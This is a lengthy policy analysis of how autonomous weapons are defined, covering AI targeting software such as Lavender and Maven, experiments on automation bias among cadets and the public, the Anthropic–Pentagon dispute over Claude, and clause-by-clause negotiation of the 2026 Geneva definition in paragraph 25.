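Reports of how common such weapons are depend heavily on the threshold used. CSIS states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and decides how to strike it. It also states that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, and names the V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to end-to-end autonomy. These statements are consistent only if a drone can be fully autonomous without being autonomous from end to end. The ICRC's threshold is lower than either, since a drone that follows a pre-programmed route and then selects a truck as its target on its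 own would meet it.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support software proposes or ranks targets while a human formally decides. Israel has used two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike against a person Lavender had proposed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think this was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

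If they are right, the problem lies higher in the chain of command. Suppose software scores each person in a database for how likely he is to be a fighter. Before any operator reviews a name, a commander who lowers the required score from 90 to 70 adds many names to the list, and a larger share of them will be wrong. An operator who then spends twenty minutes on each case may still approve many of the mistakes, because the file contains much the same information that misled the software.

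The United States used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and to attack thousands of targets in a short time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, says Maven gave the military access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

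Before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. This comparison concerns staff and speed. It does not establish that anyone approved strikes without thinking, since the software may have saved most of the labour on collecting and sorting data. The public evidence from Iran shows that software sped up the decisions, but not how good they were.

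Used in this way, Gospel, Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapons under either the ICRC's definition or the Pentagon's. A person approves the strike, and an ordinary guided bomb may carry it out. ARI considers the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military operations more urgent than autonomy as such, which diplomats in Geneva have spent a decade discussing.

### Selection before the launch

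In 2019 Merel Ekelhof extended the argument from the F-16 mission, describing targeting as a process in which many people share control long before anyone launches a weapon. Her argument is a more serious objection to the functional approach now that software does some of the targeting work that only people used to do.

A building can be selected for a strike in several steps, each of which does part of the selecting. Months beforehand, an intelligence officer decides which telephone numbers belong to the enemy. A database links one of these telephones to an address, and software combines the address with drone video and ranks the building above a hundred others. An analyst accepts the ranking, a lawyer reviews the estimate of civilian harm, and a commander approves the strike. An army could automate nearly all of these steps and, if it kept the commander's signature, the system would still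 fall well outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, while a gun that shoots down mortar shells over an empty field clearly meets it.

The definition does have the gap that the objection describes, but this is a less convincing reason to abandon the definition. As with the F-16's compound, somebody chose this building and ought to be able to explain why, whereas nobody chooses the particular truck that version 4 of the munition destroys. Both cases may involve bad decisions, but the errors occur at different points and need different remedies.

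One response is to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon system. CSIS wants the Pentagon to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands a fleet of them. It argues that Directive 3000.09 already defines autonomy by function, so the directive's logic doesn't limit the definition to munitions. This is persuasive for a program that assigns drones to targets and orders them to strike. If no person intervenes between the program's order and the strike, it makes little sense to inspect each drone and ignore the software that chose the targets.

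But this wording would not cover Lavender or Maven, because a human still intervenes in both. Another sentence in the same CSIS paper comes closer. It would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", but that is far too broad. A program that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase contributes to every strike flown from it, as does a weather forecast. If all of these count as weapons, officials who have to review each weapon will spend their time on delivery schedules and weather forecasts.

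Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, take the opposite position in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, a Council on Foreign Relations article from October 2026. They divide military action into the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of particular weapons against the resulting targets. They place decision-support systems in the targeting process and write that these "are not weapon systems". People decide whether to accept the systems' proposals and pass the targets on to operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous.

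The case for separate rules is stronger than this formal distinction suggests. With an autonomous weapon, the central problem is that the last human decision comes before anyone knows the target, so useful limits concern the area, the duration and the target profile. With target-proposing software, a person knows the target but may have poor information about it, which a limit on loitering time would not fix. Useful rules would cover the age of the data, the error rate in the current war, who sets the required score, and what an approving officer must see. They could also require armies to record how often officers refuse a proposal, since an officer who has approved four thousand in a row has probably stopped checking.

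A government that says support software belongs in another forum should be able to name that forum. Its answer is only as good as the rules that follow, and so far those are limited. The nearest thing to an international standard is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they are less likely to rely on it too much, but it is not binding.

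### How well people check a machine's advice

The value of any approval rule depends on how people respond to a machine's answers. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than human judgment.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An error in an automated decision aid started a chain of human and mechanical failures, in an organisation that was used to accepting the automated settings. The opposite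 error, overruling a system that was right, occurred in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

Accidents show what can happen but not how often, so Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or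 an AI algorithm, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. People with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. Confidence in the task mattered too. Participants who had got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

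These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they look, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment does show that the same approval step can work quite differently depending on who performs it.

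To test whether soldiers behave differently from the public, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured the errors only in the easier rounds, in which a participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

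| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same error, estimated for trials with wrong AI advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to follow correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into a mistake, and the difference held after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the result, although they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

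The most useful figure for judging an approval step is probably 8.3%. The 3.9% that the researchers emphasise is a share of all the analysed trials, including those in which the advice was correct and nobody could have made this error. The high rate of "algorithm aversion" warrants even more caution, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a cadet's first answer. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis has 516. If the confirming rounds are included, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

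There are also reasons to expect worse results in a war. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A targeting system that is right 95% of the time may be much better overall and still leave its users less alert to its errors. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

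More important, the cadets could check the advice, because the wings and tail were on the screen. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. An officer who has to approve a name from a database of suspected fighters is often in that position, because the screen may show nothing that would reveal an error, however careful the officer is. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that the most effective designs make users verify an output independently, which requires time and a second source of information.

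Human judgement without AI is an imperfect baseline. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so Ramos authorised fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but would still leave the lethal decision in close ground combat to a person. The incident supports using AI to check reports better than it supports leaving the decision to a person, because a trained officer with several independent sources made the wrong decision.

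In version 3 of the munition, software picks a radar and an operator approves the choice. The evidence suggests that approval catches many mistakes when the operator is competent, has something to check the choice against and has time to check it. If any of these is missing, approval may catch very few. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control, to emphasise deliberate and conscious judgement. That is a fair description of what the approving officer ought to supply, but "mindful" control is no easier to verify than "meaningful" control. A minimum review time or a required second source would be easier to verify than either.

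### Degrees of autonomy and the Pentagon's definitions

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn also challenge the idea of a line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. People use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill, and they want some obvious technical feature to settle whether a weapon is autonomous. Horowitz and Kahn regard autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and the choices of the people who use it. They want lawmakers to ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets.

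This resembles the old ladders of autonomy but avoids their worst fault, which was mixing flying with shooting. Horowitz and Kahn measure discretion only in the two functions the ICRC called critical. Their question also distinguishes between weapons that the definition treats alike. Phalanx, which shoots at whatever flies towards its ship at missile speed, has very little discretion, while the drones over the field near Bakhmut had much more. A commander or a weapons tester would learn more from that difference than from knowing that both are autonomous.

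A law still needs thresholds, because an official who has to decide whether a weapon requires senior approval cannot record that it is "somewhat autonomous". Discretion also has several components, such as the size of the area, the breadth of the target profile and the operating time, which do not add up to a single number. It is hard to say, for example, whether a mine with a fixed position and almost unlimited time has more discretion than a drone that searches a whole valley for ten minutes. Degrees of autonomy should probably be used to decide how strict a weapon's limits should be, once a yes-or-no definition has established that it needs some.

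In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which sets its categories for autonomy in weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. Tan, who wants an update and not an overhaul, complains that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS supports the memorandum but thinks the revision will matter only if it extends the central definition to software.

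There is a good case for Tan's more modest course, because the 2023 text already classifies most weapons sensibly and people have misread it more than it has failed. Horowitz recalls in War on the Rocks that outsiders thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots under the 2012 version, while many insiders thought it banned them.

A useful update would address the semi-autonomous category, which includes the drones from Ukraine, and define how specific a "specific target group" has to be. Drafters could count a group as specific only if the operator, or someone reporting to the operator, had observed its members.

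### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The lack of agreed terms became a commercial problem in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly over the military use of Claude. Anthropic did not want its model used in "fully autonomous weapons", a category that Directive 3000.09 does not contain. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the two fell out partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant something different by that phrase than the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems".

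The difference affects what a contract prohibits. Human Rights Watch had counted some weapons with weak supervision as fully autonomous, while France had reserved the term for weapons with no link to a chain of command. Under the French definition, a clause against fully autonomous weapons would let the Pentagon put Claude in version 4 of the munition. If the clause were read according to the directive, it might exclude even a supervised gun that defends a ship.

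Rosa Del Mar's *Autonomy Definition, Continuum, And Incremental Autonomy Creep* (2026), a digest of an interview with Paul Scharre, reports his view that the two sides disagreed mainly over who sets the rules for using the model. Definitions were probably secondary. Scharre connected the dispute to a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that sought contracts allowing any lawful use of AI tools. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class, and the directive allows them after review, so "any lawful use" would include many of the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude, whichever definition the parties chose.

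Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less on substance than their quarrel suggested. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz called Anthropic's position reasonable because large language models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons, and added that the Pentagon was neither using them that way nor talking about doing so. A weapon needs a small, narrow program that runs on board, and a general model would require much more testing. Horowitz objected only to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", saying that nobody knows what it means. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* found that the AI companies do not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and think only that they are not ready yet. Models are improving quickly, and a limit of this kind lasts only until somebody decides they are reliable enough.

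The dispute also concerned a use of Claude that was not happening, and an existing use received less attention. In the Iran war, the military used Claude through Maven as part of a process in which people approved the targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, under any of the definitions, would not have affected this use. A company worried about its model's part in killing would need a second clause specifying what the model may contribute to a target list and what the officer who approves the list must do.

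Such a clause would be hard to enforce from outside. OpenAI, which also supplies the Pentagon, has said that humans must remain responsible for the use of force, and it relies partly on classifiers, programs that screen how people use its models. A source quoted by Transformer doubted that classifiers could confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. The software can record that somebody pressed "approve", but only the military can record whether the officer looked at the target first. Many civilian companies can likewise record only the click when a person approves an AI agent's actions.

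## 2024 to September 2026: the wording agreed in Geneva

Governments in Geneva were trying to agree on a single definition while armed forces were using targeting software and self-guiding drones. The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be a treaty. After each round, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, updated the rolling text with the results. Delegations called the text's definition a "working characterization", partly so that they could change it later.

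Consensus under this treaty means only that nobody objects. "I just ask you whether you can live with it", in den Bosch told delegates on 31 August 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026). The final definition includes some phrases because a few states insisted on them, and others to limit the effect of those phrases.

### From "or" to "and"

Sari traces the wording through successive drafts and the chair's summaries. The biggest changes before the final week concerned which functions the machine has to perform.

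| Date | Functions the system performs | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | first provisional wording |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | no mention of support |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | no "identify" |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | "identify" returns, with a sub-paragraph on target parameters |
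| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | weapons whose users determine the specific target fall outside |
| 4 September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | new wording on capability, components and loss of life |

The words about support in the August 2024 draft could have covered targeting software such as Maven. They were gone by November.

The difference between the November 2024 and December 2025 drafts looks minor, but it changes which weapons count. Each draft sets a logical condition:

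- November 2024: (identify or select) and engage
- December 2025: identify and select and engage

The "or" includes machines that do both. A function counts only if the machine performs it without a human. The table applies the two conditions to five weapons, three of them versions or relatives of the radar-hunting munition.

| Weapon | Identify | Select | Engage | November 2024 | December 2025 |
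|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 of the munition, which finds and strikes radars | machine | machine | machine | inside | inside |
| Missile that recognises the one radar its crew chose | machine | human | machine | inside | **outside** |
| Munition that picks one of three trucks its operator marked | human | machine | machine | inside | **outside** |
| Bomb that flies to coordinates | human | human | machine | outside | outside |
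| Version 3, which needs approval to fire | machine | machine | human | outside | outside |

The missile and the truck-hunting munition are excluded. Excluding the missile is sensible, because its crew chose the radar and the missile only has to recognise it. Excluding the munition is harder to justify, because its software picks one of the three trucks without a human, and that choice matters a great deal if one of them has stopped outside a clinic.

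Delegations were more worried that the definition would exclude weapons like version 4. Its planners wrote the target profile, so a government could argue that people had already identified the targets and that the machine only selects and engages them. The November 2024 wording would still cover the munition, because selecting and engaging are enough. But under the December 2025 wording, this argument would exclude it and nearly every other autonomous weapon, since people write almost all target profiles.

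Sub-paragraph A of the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was meant to prevent this. Under it, a weapon is not excluded from the definition just because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In the table's terms, the machine counts as identifying a target when it matches sensor data to a profile, whoever wrote the profile. The sub-paragraph keeps version 4 within the definition but doesn't bring back the two weapons that dropped out, because their users did more than set parameters.

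The GGE could have avoided the problem by keeping the shorter wording of May 2025. In den Bosch had removed "identify" because he thought "select" already covered it, and many delegations agreed that this left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the line between the weapons under discussion and those outside the talks. Supporters of a strict "and" also cited the group's 2019 report, although the passage they cited uses "or".

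The ICRC proposed bringing "identify" back, together with a definition and the rule about parameters. This was a reversal, since the ICRC had itself folded identification into selection a decade earlier. The proposed definition described identification as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object to a target profile. It did not survive into the December draft. Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the talks:

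- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the target somebody already chose
- matching it to a profile
- writing the profile before launch
- deciding that it is a lawful target

A motion sensor can do the first, but nobody has built a machine that reliably does the last in a complicated setting. The sub-paragraph on parameters makes sense only if the word means matching to a profile, so that is the best reading, but a government that dislikes the result can still choose a different one.

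*Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) recommended returning to "select and engage", in line with Sari's view that definitions should focus on how people and machines divide the work. This recommendation is persuasive because a definition with three verbs gives a government three chances to find a human contribution and claim that the machine did not perform the whole function.

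The rule about parameters also led some delegations at the March 2026 session to fear that the definition now covered fire-and-forget and homing missiles, because these too recognise a target from characteristics that people have set. In den Bosch responded on 5 March with an exclusion for weapons whose users choose the specific target, and he reworded it in June.

### Paragraph 25

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC called the resulting definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). It did not get everything it asked for. Nigeria and Bulgaria welcomed the draft because it relied on functions rather than any particular technology. But the paragraph was still under negotiation almost until the end. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch asked delegates to leave it alone while he was still thinking about it, according to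 another transcript (United Nations, 2026). On Friday evening, 4 September, he proposed stopping the clock, which lets a conference finish its business after the deadline.

The report the GGE adopted bears that date, and the Dutch foreign minister announced on the Saturday that 128 countries had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

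Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". This combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and can do all three without the person operating it intervening. It can engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life".

Three sub-paragraphs qualify the definition. Sub-paragraph (a) contains the rule on target parameters and the exclusion for specific targets, (b) keeps a system inside the definition even if a particular use kills nobody, and (c) leaves governments free to revise the definition.

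Shortly before the adoption, the chair, in den Bosch, read into the record the understandings on which he thought the group had proceeded. They are preserved in the United Nations transcript and settle some arguments about the wording more clearly than the wording itself does. However, they are the chair's account, and the text that the 128 parties adopted was the report. Turkey also stated for the record that the definition was descriptive and that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

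### Capability and purpose

Earlier drafts covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage. India wanted "designed to" instead, which would have made the developer's purpose decisive. On 31 August the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a compromise that referred to components that "operate together to identify, select, and engage". India liked it because it lay between the two positions. Israel and Greece also preferred "to", which Israel thought tied the components more closely to the functions. But Ireland warned that "to" could refer to what designers intended rather than what the system might do, and the United Kingdom, Russia, Pakistan and the United States were among those who wanted "can" back.

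China proposed narrowing the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of battlefield lighting equipment, which might in extreme circumstances hit and kill somebody. In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. The 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War was built to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be extremely effective against tanks.

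The final wording, "is capable of", goes against the position of India and China. The chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". According to his recorded understanding, the definition does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and the group considered proposals to make it do so but did not adopt them.

This was the right choice, because an inspector can test what a weapon does but would have to learn its purpose from documents that the manufacturer writes and the army keeps. China's example doesn't show that the definition is too broad. A flare that lands on someone has not identified or selected that person, so it falls outside the definition however deadly it is.

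It can be unclear whether a weapon is capable of attacking on its own. A sentry gun with an autonomous mode plainly has this capability, even if its owner has switched the mode off. If the gun needs a software update first, it is less clear whether it already has the capability or gets it when somebody installs the update. The recorded understanding does not cover this case, which may become the most common one because manufacturers can sell the hardware years before they finish the software.

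### Components that operate together

The parts of an autonomous weapon can be in different places. A radar on one vehicle may find the target, a computer in another may choose it, and a launcher several kilometres away may fire. The November 2024 draft therefore referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and components, and by June 2026 the wording required the components to be "functionally integrated".

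Few delegations agreed on what that meant. The United Kingdom complained that the phrase had no understood definition. Mexico thought it was crucial because it made clear that the parts did not have to be physically joined. In den Bosch replaced it with "operate together", hoping the plainer words would translate better. Brazil and Pakistan accepted the new wording on the basis that it still covered parts in separate places. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was more precise and the new one possibly broader.

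In EJIL: Talk!, Sari makes a similar criticism. He reads "functionally integrated" as limiting a weapon system to the components it needs to function. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not part of the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, another may confirm what it is, and any of several launchers may fire, with these roles changing from minute to minute. The definition also depends on capability, so it could cover a sensor merely because it *might* contribute to an autonomous attack. This is why Sari worries about legal reviews.

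In den Bosch had addressed this point on 31 August, before Sari published the criticism. He told delegates that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one and avoids a term they might understand in different ways. Australia likewise understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that pass information to an autonomous weapon.

These statements are good evidence of what the negotiators intended, but they don't give a reviewer a test. Sari's criticism goes a little too far, because the whole combination has to be capable of the three functions, and a lone sensor isn't. It is still hard to decide which components belong to the combination. Counting only the parts the weapon needs would exclude the weather station, but if ten cameras watch the same road and any one of them would do, it would also exclude all ten, because the weapon doesn't need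 any particular camera. A better test might be whether a component supplies the data the system uses to identify or select its targets. That would exclude the weather station and include the cameras, whose errors can get the wrong vehicle destroyed.

### Loss of life

The word "lethal" has been in the GGE's name from the start, but governments have never agreed whether it limits the weapons under discussion. IHL has no general category of lethal weapons, and it protects civilians from death, injury and damage to their property. Stop Killer Robots wanted to drop the word, arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it.

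The draft of May 2025 defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person. That definition was dropped in September 2025. The compromise was a provision, which became sub-paragraph (b), that covers a system even if its users only destroy objects or injure people. The argument reopened in the last week, when in den Bosch added "with lethal force" to the main sentence. He told Panama that he needed the words to get consensus.

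Supporters of the addition included South Korea, Greece and Israel. Austria, Cuba and several others thought that it contradicted sub-paragraph (b). Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the definition if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived. Belgium worried about cyber weapons and weapons built to be less than lethal. Switzerland suggested "with force", and Brazil "physical force".

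Pakistan pointed out that any wording had to describe the kind of force a system can apply, not the outcome of a particular attack, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a weapon was a lethal autonomous weapon until it had fired. In den Bosch had made the same objection to wording based on results. The adopted text still refers to a result, engagement "in a way that results in loss of life", which is closer to Russia's preference for "lethal consequences". It meets the objection because the words "is capable of" appear earlier in the sentence, and the recorded understanding is that they also apply to the manner of engagement. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when it destroys only an empty truck. On this reading, the weapon that injured Panama's civilian would also be covered, provided it could have killed.

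The phrase took a long time to negotiate but probably changes little, because nearly anything that fires bullets or carries explosives can kill. The phrase mainly excludes systems with no realistic way of killing, such as some jammers. France reminded the other delegations that IHL still applies to those systems.

### Targets that people have already determined

The most important boundary in paragraph 25, set in sub-paragraph (a), depends on how specific the human decision was. Under the rule on parameters, a weapon stays inside the definition if people have only designed or programmed it, or determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The exclusion applies if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or a specific group of targets.

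Sari defends this boundary on legal grounds. Before an attack, people have to verify the target, which he divides into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is the one they mean to hit. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that doesn't show that the vehicle a sensor detects is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. If the operator has picked out one launcher, people can complete all four steps before firing. If they have picked only the category, the last step remains after they fire. The exclusion therefore separates weapons that carry out a finished human decision from weapons that have to perform the last step themselves.

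The argument in the final week was about groups and about time.

The June draft used "group" without an adjective, and in den Bosch proposed "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a specific group might be little more than a category within which the weapon would find its own targets, whereas a person would have chosen each member of a group of specific targets. In den Bosch refused because the word "group" would be pointless if a person had to choose every member. The text could then just say "specific target or targets", as Mexico, Pakistan and Austria suggested.

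In a United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Norway gave the clearest account of what the chair's phrase covers. A single enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time, even if nobody has singled out each tank. The description "enemy vehicles" identifies neither, because it applies to enemy vehicles anywhere.

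The convoy example shows why a group exclusion is useful and why Bangladesh was uneasy about it. An officer who has watched the convoy knows where it is and what is around it, which is most of what a legal judgement requires. But an ambulance could join the convoy after the officer stops looking. The missile would still be attacking the group the officer determined, so the weapon would remain outside the definition even though its software controlled whether it hit the ambulance.

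Norway's reading has a stranger consequence when an operator has identified combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield. Norway would treat a single weapon sent after all three as inside the definition, because they are neither one target nor one group. Yet three missiles, each sent after one of them, would all be outside it. It is hard to see why using one weapon instead of three should matter when a human chose every target.

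The recorded understanding supports Norway's view of the convoy but leaves the case of combatants A, B and C uncertain. According to in den Bosch, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category or class, the system determines which members to attack, so a weapon given only a category is still covered by the agreed wording. Three named combatants seem to be a group that the personnel have determined, but they are hardly a formation.

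Timing was even harder to settle. Ireland pointed out that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. If an officer marks a command vehicle at noon and a munition searches for it until evening, the vehicle may by then be carrying wounded soldiers or standing in a crowded market. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack, and in den Bosch added "and the moment of engagement" to his draft of 31 August.

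With the addition, a weapon had to meet two conditions instead of one to fall outside the definition. Turkey saw that the definition would therefore cover more weapons, including fire-and-forget weapons whose target a human had designated. Nigeria feared that the words would broaden the exclusion, but a second condition narrows it. Pakistan read the words as Turkey did and supported them because it wanted the definition to cover weapons that determine the timing of their own strikes.

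Many armed forces already own weapons that would have failed the second condition. Singapore observed that the crew of a ship cannot know exactly when a torpedo will reach a moving target. India mentioned cruise missiles. China pointed out that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War. Their users cannot fix the moment of engagement beforehand, so China thought the new wording would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. China was willing for the text to mention the moment of engagement as something people might take into account, but not as a requirement.

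Other delegations proposed softer wording. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil, France and several others supported, and the United States suggested "timing of the attack". Singapore objected that nobody can *determine* circumstances such as the weather or the enemy's next move, and proposed that personnel need only "take into account the anticipated circumstances". Brazil thought this too weak, because a user could name a target, know almost nothing about the conditions in which the weapon would strike, and still keep the weapon out of scope.

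Israel did not want such a condition. It thought the essential question was who chooses the target, not when the weapon carries out that decision, because a human has already made the critical judgement once the responsible personnel have chosen a specific target.

Israel's test is the easiest to apply and fits the reason for basing the definition on selection. It also agrees with the ICRC's 2021 test, under which a weapon is autonomous when its user does not choose the specific target. But the noon-to-evening munition shows that a user can choose the target without judging the attack. India and Singapore thought that limits on duration and area belonged elsewhere in the report. That only partly answers the problem, because those limits do not apply to weapons outside the definition. The general law still binds the people who use such weapons.

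The understanding that in den Bosch read out on the last day is close to Israel's position. It explains the exclusion in terms of who determined the targets and how specifically they did so, and does not mention timing or circumstances.

### Four weapons under paragraph 25

The table applies the adopted definition to four kinds of weapon. The mine has two rows because the answer depends on how it works.

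| Weapon | Functions it performs without a human | Who determines the specific target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine that explodes on contact | engages | nobody | probably outside |
| Naval mine that matches stored signatures | identifies, selects and engages | the mine | inside, read literally |
| Close-in defence gun in automatic mode | identifies, selects and engages | the gun | inside |
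| Loitering munition given a target class | identifies, selects and engages | the munition | inside |
| Drone locked on one vehicle | tracks and engages | the operator | outside |

A contact mine cannot tell a warship from a ferry, and if mines only react, as Sari holds, it does not select a target. He reports that delegations widely regard mines as outside the definition, and that the United States considers the CCW's existing protocol on mines a sound framework for them. But that protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea, so it is a poor reason to exclude naval mines from the definition.

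CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine, is much harder to keep out, because it matches sounds to stored signatures, which is identification in the sense assumed in the rule on parameters. The exclusion does not cover it either, because the crew that lays the mine determines a type of target rather than a particular submarine.

This also weakens China's argument about passively triggered weapons. A requirement to fix the moment of engagement could have made the wording cover a torpedo fired at a chosen ship, which is otherwise excluded. It would have made no difference to a mine, because the user knows neither the moment nor the ship. A mine can fall outside the wording only if it does not identify or select a target, or if governments later use sub-paragraph (c) to exempt it.

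A gun like Phalanx in automatic mode meets every part of the definition. The definition depends on what the gun can do without intervention, so it applies even though a sailor can switch the gun off. It also applies even though the gun mostly shoots at missiles with nobody aboard, because the gun can also kill. Czechia had asked the group not to automatically include air defences and vehicle protection systems, which have to react within seconds, but the adopted wording has no exemption for defence.

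The way the crew uses the gun could still put it outside the agreed wording for a particular attack. If an officer orders fire at one missile on the screen, a human has determined the specific target. An officer who sees four missiles approaching and switches on automatic mode to stop them might also claim to have determined a specific group, as with Norway's convoy. A crew that leaves the gun in automatic mode all night to fire at whatever approaches could not make that claim.

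The gun shows that paragraph 25 combines two kinds of test. A weapon meets the definition because of what it is capable of, which an official can establish before buying it, but it can then be excluded by what its users decide in a particular attack, which nobody knows until the attack. Whether the same gun is covered can therefore change from one attack to the next. This suits a rule about how people use weapons, but it makes it hard for an official to decide whether a purchase falls under the agreed elements. The cautious course is to assume that it does, unless the weapon has no mode in which it can find its own targets.

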